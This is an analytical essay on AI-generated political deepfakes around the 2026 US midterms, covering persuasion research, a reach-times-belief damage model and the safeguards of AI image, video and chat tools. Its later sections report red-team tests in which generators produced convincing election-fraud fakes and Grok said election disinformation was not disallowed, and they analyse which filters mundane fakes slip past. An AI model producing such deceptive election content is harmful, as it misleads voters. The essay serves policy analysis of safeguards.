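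Each of these methods picks up strange fakes more often than ordinary ones. Journalists write about a fake image of a candidate in a dress, but rarely about one that makes a crowd look a third larger. A coder can immediately spot a fake that shows a politician as a gladiator, but a well-made fake clip of a politician at a podium looks like a real one. Community notes on X have a similar bias, because volunteers must suspect a post before they write a note on it.

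This could easily change the picture from 2024. Suppose that people who contribute to the Purdue database notice 80% of the unrealistic fakes but only 20% of the realistic ones. The 54 unrealistic fakes in the sample would then stand for about 68 in circulation, and the 15 realistic ones for 75:

- Unrealistic: 54 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 68
- Realistic: 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75

Realistic fakes would make up 53% of the total instead of 22%. The detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The true rates may differ less for serious accusations, because a presidential candidate who is falsely shown taking a bribe has a strong reason to deny it loudly, and reporters will cover the denial. Mild and flattering fakes don't give anyone the same reason to object. I therefore trust the finding that outright smears of the main candidates were rare more than the finding that realistic fakes in general were rare.

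The same bias affects comparisons between years. More reporting on AI ads and more practice in recognizing them probably explain part of the rise in Wesleyan's count between May and October, but they can hardly explain a jump from $50,000 to $137 million.

### Whether the 2026 ads swayed voters

Two reports from the autumn seem to contradict each other. In mid-October, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported that figure from a poll by Scripps News and Talker Research. Six weeks later, NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the ads had not swayed voters.

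The poll is a poor measure of deception. People can report being fooled by an ad only if they later came to think it was fake. Somebody who still believes that Talarico recorded the video of his old posts would answer no, while somebody who wrongly decided that an authentic ad was fake might answer yes. Some respondents may also have been thinking of AI videos in general. The 43% is better evidence that many voters felt unsure of what they were watching, which is a harm of its own. Even voters who were fooled about whether a scene was real did not necessarily vote differently.

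The case for NPR's conclusion rests on the election results. Republicans had paid for most of the AI ads and lost heavily up and down the ballot. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

These facts show that AI ads didn't prevent Republican losses, but they don't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody can observe the same election without them. Suppose that fakes reduce Senator Calder's vote share by half a point. If she would have won 52% without them, she still wins with 51.5%. If she would have won 50.2%, she loses her seat. Newspapers would report that the fakes failed in the first case and that AI decided the election in the second, although the effect on voters was the same.

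Other influences on elections have effects much larger than half a point. The swing against the Republicans was national and would have helped Talarico whatever ads he faced. His side was also heavily outspent on advertising. In the two weeks to 11 October, pro-Democratic spending was only 27% of the $96 million spent on ads in the Texas Senate race, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). He won anyway, but this doesn't show that campaign money has no effect.

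Campaigns also spend most on attacking the opponents they fear, so strong candidates attract more fakes than weak ones. In a comparison of all 2026 candidates, the heavily deepfaked ones might well have done better than average, even if every fake reduced its target's vote. Comparing candidates who made AI ads with those who did not has the opposite problem if campaigns that are behind are more willing to take risks.

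Earlier assessments have the same weakness. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections, and Tuquero writes that AI played no outsized part in spreading misinformation in the American one. Both reasonably describe what people could see. In Indonesia that year, the party Golkar used AI to show Suharto, the dictator who had died in 2008, endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). The presidential candidate Golkar backed, Suharto's son-in-law, won. Nobody could have believed that the endorsement was real, and we can learn as little about its effect from the result as we can about the singing ad's effect from Talarico's victory.

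### How little ordinary campaign ads do

The measured effect of political advertising in general is a better basis for guessing what the 2026 ads did. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 randomized experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 people watched either real campaign ads or something unrelated. Seeing an ad moved opinions of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved the intention to vote for a candidate by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similar for attack and positive ads, and for Democrats and Republicans.

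Field experiments also suggest that campaigns have little lasting effect on voters' choices. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments, mostly on personal contact such as door-knocking, letters and phone calls, and estimated an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomized the timing of television ads in a Texas governor's race. The ads had a sizeable effect at first, but most of it disappeared within about a week. The damage that deepfakes did to Pelosi and Buma faded at a similar pace.

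There is no strong reason to expect a cartoonish AI ad to be many times more persuasive than a conventional one. The Utah Valley University experiment found that AI-made videos moved opinions about as much as real ones. If that holds for attack ads, the 2026 ads will most likely move the typical race by a fraction of a point, and most of that effect will have faded by election day unless the ads ran in the last few days of the campaign.

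To account for the five-point gap on its own, the Slovak recording would have had to move 2.5% of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. Even if every voter heard it, that is more than three times the average effect of an ad on the people who watched it. This is unlikely, but not impossible, because an apparent confession to rigging the vote is much stronger material than an ordinary ad, and the recording came out too close to the election for its effect to fade.

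Small effects are also very hard to measure. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference in voting intentions between two groups, in a race that is about evenly split, needs roughly this many people in each group:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.007² ≈ 82,000

Surveying the same people before and after the ad reduces the number of participants needed, but a study would still need far more than the few hundred or few thousand in most deepfake experiments. A typical study could therefore find no significant effect on voting even if a fake worked as well as an ordinary campaign ad, and an even smaller effect can decide a close race.

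Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, found that television ads have larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Few voters know enough about a county commissioner to find a fake of one implausible, and national reporters are unlikely to expose it. Dan's experiment, in which fake scandals damaged an invented politician, is closer to that situation than what happened to Talarico.

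## Combining belief, damage and reach

How much a fake hurts a politician depends on how many people see it, how many of them believe it, and how far it lowers the opinion of those who believe it and those who do not. A simple formula combines these:

total effect = reach × [p × B + (1 − p) × U]

Here p is the share of viewers who believe the fake, B is the average change of opinion among believers, and U is the average change among other viewers. The part in square brackets is the average change per viewer, which researchers estimate by comparing people who saw a fake with people who did not.

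In a hypothetical case, 200,000 people see a fake clip in which Senator Calder promises to close a rural hospital. If 60% believe it and lower their rating of her by 5 points out of 100, while the others lower it by 1 point, the average viewer's rating falls by 3.4 points (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1). The total across all viewers is 680,000 points, which is useful mainly for comparing this clip with other fakes about her.

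The formula works less well for fakes like the New Hampshire robocall, where the harm is lost votes and U is close to zero.

### Which inputs researchers have measured

Only some of these quantities come from data.

| Input | Measured | Still assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | 69.6% for the plausible Pelosi clip and 38.5% for the implausible ones | That other politicians and more outrageous fakes would give similar figures |
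| B | Only as part of the average change per viewer | Its size for either kind of fake |
| U | Only as part of the average change per viewer | Its size, and whether it differs between the two kinds |
| Reach | Views, likes and reposts of AI-generated posts | Whether sensational fakes reach more people than mundane ones |

Several experiments, including *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* and the one by Weikmann and colleagues, suggest that U is above zero for some fakes, but their results average believers and disbelievers together.

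Comparing the two groups of viewers would not fully solve this, because nobody assigned them to believe or disbelieve. People who reject a clip of Calder may be attentive supporters who would hardly mark her down for anything. A better method would be to tell a random half of the viewers, before the clip plays, that this particular clip is fake. If they accept this, p is near zero in their group and the average change is roughly U. Researchers could then work out B from the uninformed group:

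B = [average change − (1 − p) × U] ÷ p

If uninformed viewers lowered their rating by 4 points on average, informed viewers lowered it by 1.5 points, and 40% of the uninformed believed the clip, then B, the average drop among believers, would be 7.75 points. This assumes that viewers who work out that a clip is fake lower their rating as much as viewers who are told.

U could also be negative if viewers feel sorry for the victim of a smear. Research on other kinds of persuasion gives little reason to expect large shifts like this. *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) reports an experiment in which making participants dislike a source more did not make them move away from its opinion more often. But disliking a source is different from feeling sympathy for a politician, so this is only a weak reason to ignore negative values.

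### What a sensational fake needs to catch up

At the Pelosi acceptance rates, a sensational fake that doesn't affect disbelievers (U = 0) must do about 1.8 times as much damage per believer as a plausible one to match it. This is much harder when the plausible fake shows a believable scandal than when it shows something harmless.

Damage among disbelievers is the other way to catch up. If B is the same for both fakes and the plausible one leaves its disbelievers unmoved, the two are equal when:

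0.385 × B + 0.615 × U = 0.696 × B

U = (0.696 − 0.385) ÷ 0.615 × B ≈ 0.51 × B

The plausible fake therefore loses its advantage once a sensational fake lowers a disbeliever's opinion of its target about half as much as it lowers a believer's.

This result depends on the plausible fake having no effect on people who disbelieve it. If U were the same for both fakes, the sensational one could do as much damage only if disbelievers reacted as strongly as believers, because it would just replace some believers with disbelievers. The argument for a larger U, that unpleasant impressions linger, supports expecting damage from shocking content, not from implausibility itself.

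About a fifth of the comments that Hameleers and colleagues classified expressed neither belief nor doubt. One participant wrote, "I don't think about what she says. I don't like her." Counting everyone who did not clearly accept the clip as a disbeliever therefore makes the acceptance rate, p, too low. The table shows how the two thresholds change depending on how these comments are counted.

| Treatment of the "other" comments | p, plausible | p, implausible | Damage per believer needed if U = 0 | Damage per disbeliever needed if B is equal |
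| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as disbelief | 69.6% | 38.5% | 1.8 times the plausible fake's | 0.51 × B |
| Leave out | 86.2% | 49.5% | 1.7 times | 0.73 × B |
| Count as belief | 88.9% | 60.8% | 1.5 times | 0.72 × B |

People who insulted Pelosi or argued with her points were mostly reacting as if she had really spoken, so the last two rows are probably closer to the truth. In those rows the first threshold changes little, but the second rises from about half to more than 70%, making it harder for an implausible fake to outdo a plausible one through its effect on disbelievers alone.

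The implausible Pelosi clips were also fairly tame. A séance on the Senate floor would presumably convince far fewer people, and would do far more damage to Calder among those it did convince. Here is a comparison in which every number is an assumption, though the plausible fake's acceptance rate is close to the measured one:

- Plausible fake: 70% believe it and take off 4 points, and the rest take off none. The average loss is 2.8 points.
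- Séance: 10% believe it and take off 20 points, and the rest take off none. The average loss is 2 points.

The séance overtakes the plausible fake if disbelievers lower their rating by 0.9 points (0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89). When hardly anyone believes a clip, even a tiny reaction among disbelievers adds up. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need about 12,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small (16 × 25² ÷ 0.9²). The ranking of these two fakes therefore depends on a shift that no existing deepfake experiment could measure reliably.

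Reach multiplies everything else. If the two fakes had equal B and no effect on disbelievers, the published acceptance rates imply that the implausible one would need 1.8 times as many viewers to do as much damage. The virality figure for AI-generated images is lower, at 1.56, and it neither counts viewers nor describes sensational fakes.

### Why a bigger claim can persuade less

Making a claim more outrageous usually raises B and lowers p, so the two inputs are not independent. Psychologists have studied this trade-off since the 1950s as "message discrepancy", the distance between the position a message argues for and the one the listener already holds.

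Bochner and Insko (1966) gave people messages recommending different amounts of sleep, from eight hours a night down to none, and attributed the advice to a source with either high or moderate credibility (reviewed with related work in Nemecek, 1985, *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*). The moderately credible source changed opinions most when the advice was some distance from what people already thought, and less when it was further away. With the highly credible source, opinion change kept growing over most of the range and dropped only at the most extreme recommendation, and that drop was not statistically significant.

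One explanation, from Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), is that people feel uncomfortable when a message is far from their own view. They can remove the discomfort by changing their mind or by deciding that the source is unreliable. An extreme claim makes it easier to dismiss the source, but an expert is harder to dismiss than a stranger.

Huang, Fink and Cai (2021), in *Psychological Discrepancy in Message-Induced Belief Change*, found the same rise and fall with 448 online participants. Participants read about a fictitious bank robber and a guideline that recommended 10 years in prison. They then read that a judge had imposed 15, 30 or 50 years, and said what sentence they would give. The sentences they gave rose as the judge's went from 15 to 30 years, but fell at 50. Only 15 participants ended up below where they started, so an extreme message mostly lost influence and rarely pushed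 people in the opposite direction.

The mathematical model that fitted these data best treats a person's new opinion as a weighted average of the old opinion and the message, with less weight for messages that seem far away. In simplified form:

change in opinion = distance × (w × d) ÷ (1 + w × d)

Here w is the weight the message would have if it seemed close to the person's view, the 1 is the weight of the old opinion, and d is a discount factor that shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. The table uses invented weights and a discount factor of e^(−distance ÷ 20) to show what happens to the opinion of a person who starts at 10 years.

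| Judge's sentence | Distance | Discount | Change, ordinary judge (w = 1) | Change, highly credible judge (w = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 5 | 0.78 | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 30 years | 20 | 0.37 | 5.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 50 years | 40 | 0.14 | 4.8 years | 11.6 years |

The 50-year sentence persuades less than the 30-year one when it comes from an ordinary judge, but slightly more when it comes from a highly credible one. The more credible the source, the more extreme a claim can be before it starts to persuade less, roughly as Bochner and Insko found.

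Not everyone accepts that discrepancy itself causes the fall in persuasion. *Mathematical models of message discrepancy* (2022) proposes a model in which opinion change keeps rising with the distance between the message and the audience's view, unless the extreme message also changes something else that helps persuasion. This disagreement matters less for deepfakes, because an extreme clip also changes whether viewers think the recording is real.

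The discounted weight has a similar role to p in the formula for fakes, and the distance has a similar role to B. If disbelievers are unaffected, making Calder's behaviour more outrageous will increase the damage at first, then reduce it once belief falls faster than the damage per believer grows. The turning point should depend on where people see the clip. The fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly's withdrawal imitated a trusted broadcaster, which probably let it make a bigger claim than an unknown account could.

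The curve should not be applied directly to fakes, because the sleep experiment varied how far the advice was from the listener's own opinion, whereas a fake's plausibility depends on how far it is from what the audience expects of the politician. Nemecek suspected that violated expectations might explain the whole effect of distance, and tested this by varying the two separately in an experiment with 183 students. Distance had an effect of its own, so neither can replace the other.

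A moderate surprise can also make a speaker more persuasive. Nemecek describes an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) in which a convicted mobster was more credible and persuasive when he argued against his own interest, for giving law enforcement more power. In a study of statements about Watergate, surprising statements persuaded more than expected ones, but the most surprising were somewhat less effective. The researchers, Wood and Eagly, suggested that people had begun to doubt that the speaker really made the statement, as viewers of an implausible deepfake do. Both findings fit the Pelosi clips fairly well. A Speaker who attacks her own party is speaking against her interest, so fewer people believe the clip is real, but those who do may find it more revealing.

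The older experiments also measured a different outcome. Participants said how much sleep people need or how long a robber should spend in prison, so a message they dismissed barely changed their answers. But a claim can make people dislike a politician even if they don't agree with it. If U is above zero, the damage need not fall to zero as a fake becomes absurd, and if U grows with the shock, the damage may not fall at all. The older curve is therefore a better guide to misperceptions than to reputational damage.

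### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In most deepfake experiments, everyone in a group sees the fake, so reach does not vary. In a May 2024 *Science* study, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated both reach and persuasion for news about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook. They defined impact as the combination of exposure and persuasive influence, which corresponds to reach times the part of the formula in square brackets.

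According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, researchers showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each affected their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political slant. The researchers then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated among Facebook's roughly 233 million American users from January to March 2021.

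VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two survey experiments, one of which had 10,122 participants and used 90 articles. False stories lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points on average, but not simply because they were false. The best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were dangerous, so a true story could lower intentions too.

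The field data gave a very lopsided result:

| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Vaccine-sceptical links that they did not flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of each view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions per Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The flagged links accounted for 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, reached more than 50 million users and had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Its facts were accurate, but the headline encouraged readers to blame the vaccine before anyone had established the cause of death.

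The figures for the flagged links fit the formula well. Their 8.7 million views across 233 million users come to about 0.037 views each, so an average loss of 0.05 points per user implies about 1.3 points per view (0.05 ÷ 0.037), close to the 1.5 points in the surveys. At that rate, the flagged links would have needed around 400 million views to match the total effect of the unflagged stories. Persuading twice as many of their viewers would have closed very little of the gap.

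There is strong evidence that reach can outweigh belief and damage per viewer. In the experiments on political fakes, acceptance rates differ by a factor of about two, and damage per viewer perhaps by a factor of a few. Audience sizes can easily differ by a factor of a hundred. A dull fake that a popular account posts to millions can therefore do more harm than a very damaging one that a few thousand people see.

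But the Facebook study cannot show whether plausible fakes have more impact than sensational ones. The unflagged stories were real journalism, and many owed much of their reach to mainstream outlets with large audiences, which would not knowingly publish a deepfake as authentic footage. Facebook also reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, which may explain part of the gap in views. Without the flags, the microchip stories might have reached many more people.

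The damage estimates are less certain than the view counts. The surveys recorded people's intentions right after they read a headline, and the researchers assumed that Facebook users would react similarly. Multiplying effects by views also assumes that a person's tenth alarming headline influences them as much as the first, which is probably an overestimate. MIT Sloan (2024) reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without this content, but that figure depends on converting intentions into behaviour.

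Elections differ from vaccination as well. People had to make a decision about a new vaccine, and many were undecided, while most voters in a national race already have a party and a settled view of the candidates. A misleading story about a little-known candidate for local office may be closer to the vaccine case, although it would reach far fewer people. Reach also needs a narrower definition in an election, because views from people who cannot vote in Calder's state do not lose her any votes.

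News coverage can show a fake to many people who know it is fake. If a television report plays the séance clip to 3 million viewers and explains that it is fabricated, p among those viewers is close to zero, and the effect on Calder is roughly 3 million × U.

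## What the evidence implies for AI generators' safeguards

Companies that run AI generators have to decide in advance which requests their systems will refuse. The research on belief suggests an argument that they are guarding against the wrong fakes:

1. People believe plausible fakes more often than outlandish ones.
2. Fakes do harm mainly when people believe them.
3. Current safeguards mostly react to requests that look shocking or conspiratorial.
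4. A generator could recognize a request for a mundane false statement.

If all four premises are true, companies should worry less about requests to depict Senator Calder leading a séance and more about requests to depict Calder announcing a subsidy rate half a point below the real one. The evidence supports the premise about belief and part of the one about harm. The other two premises are weaker, and software will probably never be good at recognizing an ordinary false statement. But a company can guard against mundane fakes without judging whether a statement is false, because it knows that a realistic video of Calder made by its own software does not show a real event.

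### Which believable fakes matter

People accepted the plausible Pelosi clip far more often than the implausible ones, and better generators will probably widen that gap. OpenAI warned in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, a safety document published with the image generator in April 2026, that greater realism could allow more convincing political deepfakes. It repeated the warning for the next version in September.

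Some fabrications do harm mainly when people believe them. A voter who does not believe a false polling date still votes on the right day, and a farmer who does not believe the subsidy clip still knows the real rate. But clips can damage reputations even when doubted, as Pelosi and von der Leyen lost standing from clips that viewers mostly doubted. The evidence therefore supports adding protection against believable fakes, but not dropping the existing protection against outlandish ones.

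Many believable fakes are harmless, like the clip of Pelosi calling for unity. The fakes to worry about are the ones that would fool people and change what they do or think, such as a false voting deadline, a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, or an invented promise to close a hospital.

### The Brennan Center's tests

The best recent evidence on what safeguards catch comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Its researchers tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

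The researchers tested text first. Using the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, they put false claims to six chatbots, including some about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six disputed every claim, even when pressed. In a podcast transcribed in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, said this surprised him because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with the person asking.

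The chatbots did worse on details. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. When the researchers asked whether somebody could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, correctly rejected the idea but got a procedural fact wrong, saying that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. No state requires that.

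The researchers then asked for images, video and audio that would support the same conspiracy theories. Every tool they tested produced convincing fakes, including one of someone pushing a pile of mail ballots into a drop box, a forged government memo about millions of ineligible people voting, and one of an invented raid on a voter registration event. Norden says every tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive files. That is less precise than a refusal rate, but it is very different from the earlier result, in which all six chatbots rejected the claims.

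Some tools only partly refused. Runway, a video and image generator, made the scene the researchers described but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed points out that this substitution is easy to undo and argues that outright refusal is sometimes better. ChatGPT's faster version also applied the rules less strictly than its slower one, but OpenAI has since fixed this difference.

The researchers repeated the image tests in October, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, report that only one of the companies behind the six generators had made real safety improvements. That company was OpenAI. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, whereas it had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring. Two tools had become easier to misuse:

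- Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.
- Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), an invisible watermark remained.

The gap between text and images makes sense given what each request contains. Journalists, courts and officials have repeatedly rebutted in print the claim that voting machines are rigged, and a chatbot asked about it can draw on those rebuttals. A request for a picture of somebody putting ballots into a box contains no claim. The picture shows an ordinary scene and becomes a falsehood only when somebody posts it as evidence of fraud.

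In these tests, image tools often illustrated conspiracy theories when asked, which is evidence against the premise that safeguards mostly react to conspiratorial requests. The tests included no requests for mundane fakes of candidates, so they provide little evidence about such fakes. They do not show that a false subsidy announcement gets through more easily than a fake ballot scene.

### What existing filters look for

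Older safeguards have sometimes caught mundane fakes. In January 2024 OpenAI announced that its image generator DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*. Such a rule blocks both the subsidy clip and the séance. Greene and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI rejected over 250,000 requests to depict members of the two major presidential tickets in the month before the 2024 election. Many of those requests were probably harmless, and the figure does not show how many would have produced a deceptive image.

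A single invented sentence could be enough to cause a refusal. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked DALL·E 3 for a picture of a page from a real policy document with an invented sentence added. DALL·E 3 refused on the grounds that it could not falsely attribute statements to organizations or documents. A page of text isn't shocking, so the false attribution triggered the refusal.

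In tests from the same period, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) found that all four image tools it tested were weak on fakes about voting, while only some were weak on fakes of candidates. Midjourney did worst, producing election disinformation in 65% of test runs. A rule that blocks candidates' faces does not stop a fake picture of ballots in a dumpster, which shows no candidate.

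OpenAI now uses several layers of filters. As OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) explains, one system checks the text of a request and can refuse it before any image exists. A second model checks the text again together with any uploaded pictures. It also examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested all of this with prompts that it had designed to break its rules, and the results for the "Political" category were:

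| Generator | Made a safe image | Blocked the image | Showed an image that broke the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |

All nine percentages are consistent with a test of 282 prompts, which would mean that three, one and two images got through. Those counts are too small to rank the generators, and OpenAI found no significant difference between them.

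The larger uncertainty is what counted as safe. An automated grader compared each image with OpenAI's rules, so any image the rules don't forbid is safe by definition. If the grader passed a realistic picture of a senator beside a chart with a slightly wrong number on it, that picture would add to the 90% counted as safe. A low failure rate on this test is therefore good evidence that the filters enforce the company's rules, but not that the rules cover mundane fakes.

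### Why an ordinary false statement is hard to recognize

Suppose somebody asks for a video of Calder saying, "We will keep the subsidy at four per cent," when the true figure is four and a half. The clip is false, but the sentence has the same grammar, vocabulary and tone as the true one, and the picture shows a senator at a lectern. A filter that examines only the request and the finished video cannot tell that the clip is false.

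The filter would need outside information, including an up-to-date record of what Calder has said. It would then have to determine whether the difference is a lie, a rounded number, a proposal she might adopt next week, or a line in a play. For some fakes no such record can exist, as with the claim that Michal Šimečka had talked privately about the price of beer.

Chatbots' performance on news, which depends a lot on timing, gives an idea of how well such checking would work. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions by NPR and NewsGuard, based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well in August, although the AI summaries at the top of search results were less reliable, depending on the product.

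Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got worse results. Since February it has put neutral questions about new claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing its own articles on those claims. The chatbots made multiple errors. For instance, Grok said that an AI-generated image of burning Jewish charity ambulances showed a real scene from an arson attack in London.

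A similar failure occurred in the Texas Senate race. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated false claims from the video, which had links to Russia.

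The difference probably arose because fact-checkers and journalists had already written about many of the older narratives. A generator has the least to draw on, because it receives the request before the false claim has appeared anywhere and anyone could have rebutted it.

Even a fairly accurate checker would block many legitimate requests. Suppose that a generator receives 1,000 requests for clips of politicians stating policies, that 50 of them are for deceptive false statements, and that the checker catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the others:

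- Deceptive requests blocked: 50 × 0.8 = 40
- Legitimate requests blocked: 950 × 0.1 = 95

Only about 30% of the blocked requests (40 ÷ 135) would be deceptive, and 10 deceptive requests would still get through. These rates are invented, but when most requests are legitimate, even a small error rate produces many wrong refusals.

Voting procedures are the main exception. Election officials publish polling dates, registration deadlines and lists of candidates, and each question about them has one right answer. OpenAI already shows ChatGPT users information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles the rules with state and local officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). A company could check the voting date in a requested poster against the same data. This would have helped little with the New Hampshire robocall, which told people to save their vote but did not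 misstate any date. A rule against discouraging people from voting covers that case.

A campaign may also be able to check its own chatbot's answers. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that these chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign does not endorse. Such false statements would be mundane and unintended. Unlike the company that made the model, the campaign has a list of its candidate's positions and a strong reason to compare the answers with it.

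### Rules that do not depend on truth

A company can write rules about the subject of a request, whose face or voice the result uses, what format it imitates, or how the file is marked. The table shows what each rule would probably do with three fakes about Calder. In the last one, an invented newsreader announces that Calder has withdrawn from the race, and Calder does not appear.

| Rule | Calder gives a slightly wrong subsidy rate | Calder leads a séance | Fake bulletin announces her withdrawal |
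| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse shocking or conspiratorial content | Makes it | May refuse | Makes it |
| Refuse a real person's likeness without consent | Refuses | Refuses | Makes it |
| Refuse imitation news bulletins and false voting instructions | Makes it, unless it looks like a broadcast | Makes it, unless it looks like a broadcast | Refuses |
| Add a provenance mark | Makes and marks it | Makes and marks it | Makes and marks it |

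Only a rule about shocking content treats the subsidy clip more leniently than the séance. The likeness rule catches both, and applying it doesn't require knowing the subsidy rate. It would also have stopped the realistic fake video of Talarico reading out his old posts, which a truth check might have passed because he did write them.

Likeness rules miss fakes that show no real person and fakes that people make of themselves. They would not have stopped Jasmine Crockett from enlarging the crowd in her own ad. They also depend on the generator recognizing the person, which is easy with Pelosi but much harder with a candidate for county commissioner, whose voters may have the least other information to check a fake against.

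One solution is to require consent from anyone depicted instead of keeping a list of famous people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, the rules for its video app, took roughly this approach. People could create a "character" from their own face and voice, decide who could use it, and withdraw permission later. OpenAI also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not created a character. Under a consent rule, a local politician would get the same protection as a president, as long as the software detected that an uploaded picture showed a real person.

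The fake RTÉ bulletin about Catherine Connolly would have worked without any footage of her, which shows why a format rule is a useful addition. Such a rule could also block film-makers, who may need a fictional news bulletin, so it makes sense to limit it to real broadcasters' names and logos and to real elections.

Provenance marks refuse nothing. Their value depends on whether somebody detects the mark and tells viewers, and on how viewers then react.

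OpenAI introduced a different kind of rule in October. Requests for images that depict election interference or might discourage voting now produce cartoonish illustrations instead of photorealistic ones. The company says it wants to reduce the risk that people mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence while still allowing social commentary.

This rule would not affect the subsidy clip, which neither shows interference nor discourages voting. Extending it to all pictures of real politicians made without their consent would affect mundane fakes more than satire, because a mundane fake usually needs to look real to work and a joke often does not. A cartoon of Calder at a séance is still funny, but a cartoon of Calder announcing a subsidy rate is useless to somebody trying to pass it off as footage. Some harm would remain, because a cartoon can still spread a false claim or embarrass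 its target, as the singing Talarico may have done.

### The companies' current rules

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' published rules in June. The table combines that comparison with OpenAI's own documents.

| Company | Tools | Rules about elections and politicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Images, Sora | Bans election interference, discouraging people from voting, deception about where content came from, and mass campaign messaging for or against a candidate. Marks images with an invisible watermark and a signed record. |
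| Google | Gemini, Nano Banana, Veo | Has rules against deceptive content in search, in ads and on YouTube. Its election statement does not discuss rules to stop its generators from making such content. Watermarks everything they produce. |
| Meta | Meta AI, Llama | Llama's terms ban creating or promoting disinformation. Its election statement has nothing on safeguards for Meta AI or Llama. |
| xAI | Grok | Has no clear election policy. |
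| ElevenLabs | Voice generator | Has an election policy and some safeguards. |
| Anthropic | Claude | Bans misuse in elections. Offers no image, video or audio generator. |

Grok's lack of a rule showed in the Brennan Center tests. It told the researchers that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities.

Generators' safeguards vary as much in practice as in policy. For Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself*, the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to place fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. Grok allowed anything. Two OpenAI products had very different rules about likeness, with ChatGPT's 4o image generator allowing about half of the figures and Sora being highly restricted.

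In 2024, CCDH found that at least six popular voice-cloning tools could easily produce convincing election disinformation in the voices of leading American and European politicians, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Mundane audio fakes deserve particular attention because people are worse at detecting fake audio than fake video.

### Satire, translation and campaigns' own use

Strict likeness rules would also block legitimate work. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay about OpenAI's launch decisions for image generation, describes public figures as a tricky case because news, satire and the interests of the person shown can be hard to separate. The stated goal was to allow as much creative freedom as possible while preventing real harm. Few politicians would consent to a sketch that mocks them, so a rule that always requires consent would let them block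 it. The cartoon rule avoids this problem better than a refusal does.

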